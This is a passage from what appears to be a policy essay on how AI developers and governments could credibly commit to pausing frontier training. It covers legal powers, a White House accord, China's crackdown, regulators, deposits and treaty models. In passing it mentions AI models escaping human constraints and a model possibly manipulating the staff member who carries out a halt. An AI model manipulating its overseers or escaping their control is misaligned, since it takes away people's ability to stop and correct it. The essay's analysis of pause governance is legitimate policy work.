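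A supply-chain label only takes customers away, so it cannot make a company train a model, but the threat of one could change a developer's decision. In the earlier model of who bears the losses from a pause, a developer with no state backing expected to lose 30 by continuing and 20 by pausing, so it paused. If the government threatens to penalize pausing with a further loss of 15, the expected loss from pausing rises to 35 and the developer continues. If the developer thinks the courts have an even chance of cancelling the penalty, the expected loss from pausing is only 27.5, so it pauses. Independent courts can therefore make a promise to pause more believable even if they never rule on a pause.

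The Defense Production Act is the more direct threat. As it stood in early 2026, the Act let the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. That power could plausibly cover access to an existing model. It would be harder to apply to a model that nobody has trained, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could argue that a developer regularly supplies new models, so the next one is the same kind of product. No court appears to have ruled on this question. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Act more modestly, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

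The closest American precedent is from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to stop a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do this without authority from Congress, and the steelworkers then struck for more than seven weeks. A future Congress could grant that authority for AI. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligent AI, though The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

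Even with clear legal authority, a government would find it difficult to enforce an order to train a model. A court can verify a delivery of steel more easily than it can tell whether researchers are doing their best work. Researchers could also resign, and many have publicly supported having the option to slow down. A government determined to continue might do better to direct chips and data centres to a rival developer. The first developer would have kept its promise to pause, but the dangerous work would continue at the rival.

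The government could also restart training by taking control of the company. If it acquired the shares that control Anthropic's board, as Porcaro imagines, it could appoint directors who wanted to resume. No judge would need to decide whether the government can force a company to train, although the staff could still leave.

### The White House accord

At the end of September, after rejecting regulation, Trump reached a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, and accept outside evaluation. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce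 it.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these deadlines, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
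| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These steps are small, but outsiders can check some of them. By New Year, they should know whether six of the world's most important AI companies have hired auditors. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

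The accord also does not define a level of danger at which a developer should stop training, or commit the government to accepting such a halt. If an auditor found that a model was unsafe and reported it, the company and the White House would still be free to decide how to respond.

The task force that agreed the deadlines could become useful if officials changed their minds. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice-chairs include Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Officials who could assess a threat, relax antitrust policy and reassure the military would therefore already be meeting the developers. But the task force also represents departments that want to use the models, so developers may also learn from it that a pause would be unwelcome.

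### How China stopped its technology companies

Chinese officials have more direct ways to halt a company. On 3 November 2020 they stopped Ant Group, the payments and lending company linked to Alibaba, from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest listing on record. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier, and many observers took the suspension as a response. But the regulators also had good reason to worry about moral hazard. Banks and other investors funded about 98% of the loans that Ant arranged, so Ant earned fees while others bore most of the losses.

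The government then turned to other companies. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after Didi listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. By 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value, though a weak economy also contributed. A share buyback in 2023 valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the value investors had expected in 2020.

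China therefore appears better able than the United States to stop a leading company at short notice, and willing to let shareholders take enormous losses. But it later eased its campaign against the large internet companies. After Chinese shares plunged in March 2022, senior officials promised to support the market and finish the campaign soon, and in 2025 China passed a law to promote private business. Having seen what the campaign did to investment, officials may now be slower to halt a successful company.

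The campaign also differs from an AI training pause in how much foreign competition matters. China blocks many American internet services, so Alibaba's customers could not simply move to Amazon or Google, but an AI developer that stopped training would fall behind competitors abroad. The Cairo Review also argues that Beijing has little need to seize its developers because it can already influence them through model registration, data rules and access to computing. Heavy-handed control could drive away the researchers China needs to catch up.

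Official Chinese writing has begun to treat loss of control over AI as a serious danger. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue for a halt.

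A government whose developers were behind would still want them to catch up before pausing. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stop on the same day, China stays six months behind throughout the pause. If each country stops when its models reach a set level of capability, the Americans stop first, and Chinese developers close the gap before stopping too. Washington would presumably prefer a pause that starts everywhere on the same date, and Beijing one that starts at the same capability. The two governments could both believe that AI had become too dangerous to continue and still fail to agree on when to stop.

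## What could bind both the developer and the state?

A developer's promise to pause is hard to believe if its government can overrule it or go back on its own promise to allow a pause. An arrangement that binds both has to put some of the decision, or some of the money, out of their control. The table compares the main options against the four tests for a believable promise.

| Device | What it mainly helps with | How a determined government could undo it |
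|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Defining the trigger; getting the state to allow a halt | Replace its leaders or change the law |
| Failure plans and bans on rescue | Making the developer want to stop | Ignore the plan or find an exception |
| Forfeitable deposit | Making the developer want to stop | Reimburse the developer |
| State payment for a halt | Making the developer want to stop | Stop paying |
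| Embedded evaluators | Letting outsiders see the halt | Classify their findings |
| Agreed capability limits | Defining the trigger | Press for an exemption |
| Treaty with inspections | Getting the state to allow a halt; letting outsiders see it | Cheat or withdraw |

### A regulator that ministers cannot overrule

Central banks are the best-known case of governments giving away a decision they expect to get wrong. Once everyone has agreed on wages and prices, a government is tempted to create a little more money to raise employment. People foresee this, so prices rise anyway. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But the banker should not care about inflation alone, because shocks such as a jump in oil prices would then badly hurt the economy.

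The same reasoning works in the pause model. The state expected harm of 60 if training continued, and it refused to pause once it stood to lose 80 by stopping. If the decision instead belonged to a regulator who counted harm at one and a half times the state's figure, or 90, the regulator would order the pause. If a rival's progress then raised the loss from stopping to 110, the regulator would let training continue. A regulator with no discretion to let training continue would make a firmer promise, but the government would have more reason to abolish that regulator.

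Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation, although countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to create such banks. Anyone can also compare a central bank's inflation target with the published figure, but an AI regulator would have no equivalent measure of danger.

A legislature can also take back what it has delegated. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines how the English crown faced this problem. Kings had forced subjects to lend to them and had sometimes failed to repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, and the crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. The government could then borrow far more than before. Its promise to repay was believable because people who would lose from a default, including many lenders, now had a say in whether it happened. Later historians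 have pointed out that trust came slowly, since interest rates stayed high for decades.

This example is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. If a government breaks its word on a pause, the danger falls on the general public, who are hard to organise. Shareholders have the most money at stake, and they may want training to resume.

A government that owns shares in a developer is one of those shareholders. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises advise governments to separate the officials who manage their shares from those who regulate the market. France had roughly this arrangement when its nuclear safety authority oversaw EDF. The separation works only if the head of government, who oversees both groups, leaves the regulator alone. That is doubtful in the United States, where the Supreme Court has left even the Federal Trade Commission dependent on the White House. Congress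 might be unable to give an AI regulator the protection from dismissal that Rogoff's banker needs.

If a government ran the most advanced AI project itself, the separation would have to exist inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run at once. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them, would carry out the order. A written justification would be due within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, but a board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would decide whether to restart.

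The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before the model gained new permissions. Going ahead would take a supermajority and a documented argument that the model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts anyone can yet make such an argument for very advanced models and concludes that pauses are likely.

These rules make stopping easy and restarting hard, which makes sense when a mistaken halt would do less harm than a mistaken restart. They also carry some risk of sabotage by staff, which she accepts. Their weak point is the board's independence, because a president who could dismiss its members would in practice also control the restart.

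### Making a rescue harder to expect

Since 2008, banking regulators have tried to make it believable that governments will refuse to rescue failing banks. Large banks must write plans for their own failure. The authorities can take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running, and make shareholders and then bondholders pay for the losses. A government with a workable plan no longer has to choose between rescuing a bank and letting its collapse cause chaos.

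A similar plan for an AI developer would settle in advance who guards its models, who keeps them running for hospitals and government agencies, and who takes over its data-centre leases. Its owners would lose their money, so they would have more reason to avoid an accident.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that after 2008 lenders charged the largest American banks considerably more for the same risk of insolvency, which suggests they had come to expect larger losses. But when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss authorities set aside their plan for winding it up and arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Holders of about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds lost everything, while shareholders received about 3 billion francs. That month the US government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley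 Bank, but not its shareholders.

A partial success of this kind is still useful for a pause. A government can protect a developer's customers without weakening the developer's reasons to be careful, provided that the owners and managers bear losses. This pressure may not work if it is applied too late, because a developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose.

Legal bans on rescue have a worse record. Under the EU's treaties, member states are not liable for one another's debts, yet euro countries lent to Greece in 2010. In 2012, the EU's highest court ruled that such loans were lawful if they came with strict conditions.

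An American ban on rescuing a single AI developer could even backfire. Since 2010, the law has let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans only through broad programmes, not to rescue a single company. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that expect help only in a general crisis have a reason to take the same risks as other banks. If the ban still allowed help for the whole AI industry, it would give developers the same reason to take the same risks as each other.

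### A deposit the developer can lose

The house buyer in Schelling's example made his claim believable with a bet he would lose if the claim proved false. A developer could do the same by placing money with a third party, who would keep it if the developer resumed training too early.

Suppose that resuming early is worth g to the developer, that outsiders would detect it with probability q, and that the state would reimburse a share r of the lost deposit D. The developer keeps its promise if

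q(1 − r)D > g.

If g is 30 and the chance of detection is 60%, the deposit must exceed 50. If the state would reimburse half of the deposit, the deposit must exceed 100, and if the state would reimburse all of it, no deposit is large enough. A deposit therefore works badly for a company with a soft budget constraint unless the government has also made reimbursement difficult.

The choice of third party also matters, because Schelling's seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet. A rival developer that stood to receive the money would demand a high price to cancel, but it would also have a reason to invent violations, so someone else would have to judge whether a violation had occurred. The money would also have to be held abroad, because the home government could order a domestic bank to return it.

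The oil and gas industry in Texas provides some evidence on the effects of bonds. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that when the state made producers post bonds against environmental damage, some small firms with poor records left and pollution fell. Production by the largest firms did not change. The bonds mainly affected companies that could otherwise have escaped their debts through bankruptcy.

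For a leading AI developer, the deposit would have to be very large. Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If resuming early raised that value by 1%, its owners would gain $14 billion, so the threat of losing a $10 billion deposit would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to be caught.

### Paying for a halt

A state could instead use the soft budget constraint to support a pause. In the pause model, a developer with a moderately dangerous project stopped only when the state covered half the cost. The state would have to pay for the pause, not just promise to keep the company in business, because a company can accept general support and keep training.

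Suppose the state agrees to cover half of what a ten-month pause costs the developer. It could pay a tenth of that sum at the end of each month, after inspectors confirm that training is still stopped. The developer would then have a reason to let inspectors in, which would make the pause easier to verify. But a government that later wanted training to restart could stop paying. To bind itself, the state would have to give the full sum to a third party at the start, with instructions to release it month by month.

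Developers might also start dangerous projects to be paid for stopping them. The state could limit this by covering only wages and the cost of idle computers, not the profits a developer says it has lost.

The United States has long paid farmers to leave environmentally sensitive fields unplanted, usually for 10 to 15 years. The scheme shows that a government can pay many people not to do something and check that they comply, though fields are easier to observe than training runs. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up grain prices, the government let farmers in the last year of their contracts leave early. Its commitment weakened when the idle land became more valuable, much as a commitment to an AI pause might weaken in a close race.

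### Laws and evaluators

Few governments have given themselves a clear power to stop AI. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments and found seven with binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Most suspend a service or restrict its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labels.

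Only one of these binding provisions applies to the general-purpose models that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission is also separate from the governments that own shares in developers. It could in principle require Mistral to withdraw a model without asking the French state, just as the European aviation agency could ground Airbus's aircraft.

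But the power covers only a model's availability on the market, not the training of its successor. Of the instruments Perez examined, those that deal with delaying development are voluntary. A California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order a running system shut down after a defined incident.

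Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm or nearly done so. The system was stopped in only 241 of them. Institutions such as companies, agencies and courts made 209 of those stops, and built-in technical controls made the other 32. In another 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. In 506 of these, the missing element was legal or institutional authority.

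This supports giving regulators more power, though Perez counted harms from fake images and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the total. However, among systems that act with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. The data also cover systems already in use, so they provide little evidence about stopping a training run.

Better access could at least let outsiders see whether a halt has happened. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of one model in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, neither of which it had announced at the time. These delays may have made its models safer, but they could not reassure a rival that didn't know about them.

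Evaluators placed inside a company could report a halt as it happened. Their access currently depends on the company's consent, and Perez recommends making that access legally enforceable. A government that wanted to hide a restart could still classify their findings. An evaluator who reported to authorities in more than one country would be harder to silence, though developers and their governments would both worry about leaks.

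### Agreeing on limits in advance

OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". On 23 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

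Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower figures mean better prediction. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. An agreement would set a perplexity floor that no developer could go below without approval, which would be a far clearer trigger than phrases such as "as appropriate".

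But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without improving its text prediction, and a limit on perplexity could push developers towards that kind of training. A developer could then comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous.

A combination of measures would be harder to get around, but it would also give developers more to argue about. Neither proposal binds anyone yet, and a government could still urge the developer it backs to ask for an exemption.

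### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A government that wants to keep its lead may promise to limit both the danger and the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows when a government can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

The example begins with an AI that can automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The government promises to keep the hazard rate at or below 0.0492 a month, which means at most about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in any month. It also promises that no stage will arrive more than 12 months behind the full-speed schedule, which is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. Development can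 therefore take at most 30 months.

Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings. If the developer devotes all its computing to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. The work takes longer if safety research is less productive than assumed. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed level, the developer cannot keep both promises under any rule.

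Gan shows that one policy keeps both if productivity is above 0.69 of the assumed level. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the example, so after the delay one eighth of it does the work that half would have done a year earlier, and the rest can go to safety. At exactly 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy keeps both.

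In this version the developer serves no customers for 30 months. It loses all of the value of its services over the first two years, and 13% of their value over five years. Few private companies could finance that, so the state would probably have to pay. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of preparation is enough, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

The figures for speed and danger come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys, that computing power keeps growing whatever the rule, and that lessons from early models make later ones safer. The analysis includes the rival only as the 12-month deadline. Even so, the result is a useful warning that a government may have to break a promise if it commits to both a strict safety limit and a short delay without evidence about safety research. Outsiders who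 know how much the government values its lead can guess which promise it would break.

### Agreement between rival states

A government can accept a mutual pause more easily than pausing alone, but each side must be able to detect a secret restart in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time each side has.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. At first, the lagging country makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause, which shortens the time needed to catch up. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause can catch up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years can do so in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

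Less time to respond means that inspectors must find cheating faster. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the agreement collapses into a race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.32. If inspectors would uncover cheating at a rate of m a month, and w months remain in which to respond, this requires

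m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 0.0556. The two conditions can both be met only while w is at least 6.89 months, which in the example is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
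| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |

The follower can catch up sooner when the two countries are more alike. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement is possible only if monitoring becomes cheaper. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years, which is much longer than that.

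Gan invented the payoffs, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time, which a rival might find intolerable. The example also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss, even though the leader would still reach the final stage first after restarting on schedule.

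Belief in extreme danger can weaken a pause agreement. In Gan's wider scenario, where a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart if the follower cheats. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement becomes workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

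In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows. If the agreement also froze the follower's computing power, that time would stay at 12 months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that could help, including limits on chip production, a global register of chips, hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount, and licences that chips need to keep working. If two rival governments both had to renew each licence, either could stop the chips, but restarting them would require both. That would bind a state more tightly than almost any domestic law, which is also why governments might reject it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tools are not ready for use, particularly those that require new hardware.

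### Losing the ability to stop

These arrangements also depend on governments still being able to find the computers and control the models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but the argument applies to anyone who wants to keep a halt possible.

One threat to a treaty limiting large training runs is that developers learn to train the same model with less computing. Estimates of this improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ after two years at the low estimate, and about 3 × 10²² at the high one. The treaty would then have to cover ever smaller groups of chips. Methods for training across many scattered sites would make inspections even harder.

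Another threat is that somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model before the pause begins. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster could run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. A pause is therefore much easier to verify if it begins before such a model is trained.

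Barnett considers both kinds of loss almost impossible to reverse. Governments could more easily reverse a refusal to accept inspections or the political influence of AI companies. A state that waits for better politics may therefore lose the technical means of stopping before the politics improve, and nobody knows how to tell in advance when that will happen.

Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. None of this requires a developer to stop now. Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large data centres. Chipmakers would then lose customers, and governments would find it harder to confront the companies that own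 those data centres, some of which also develop leading AI models.
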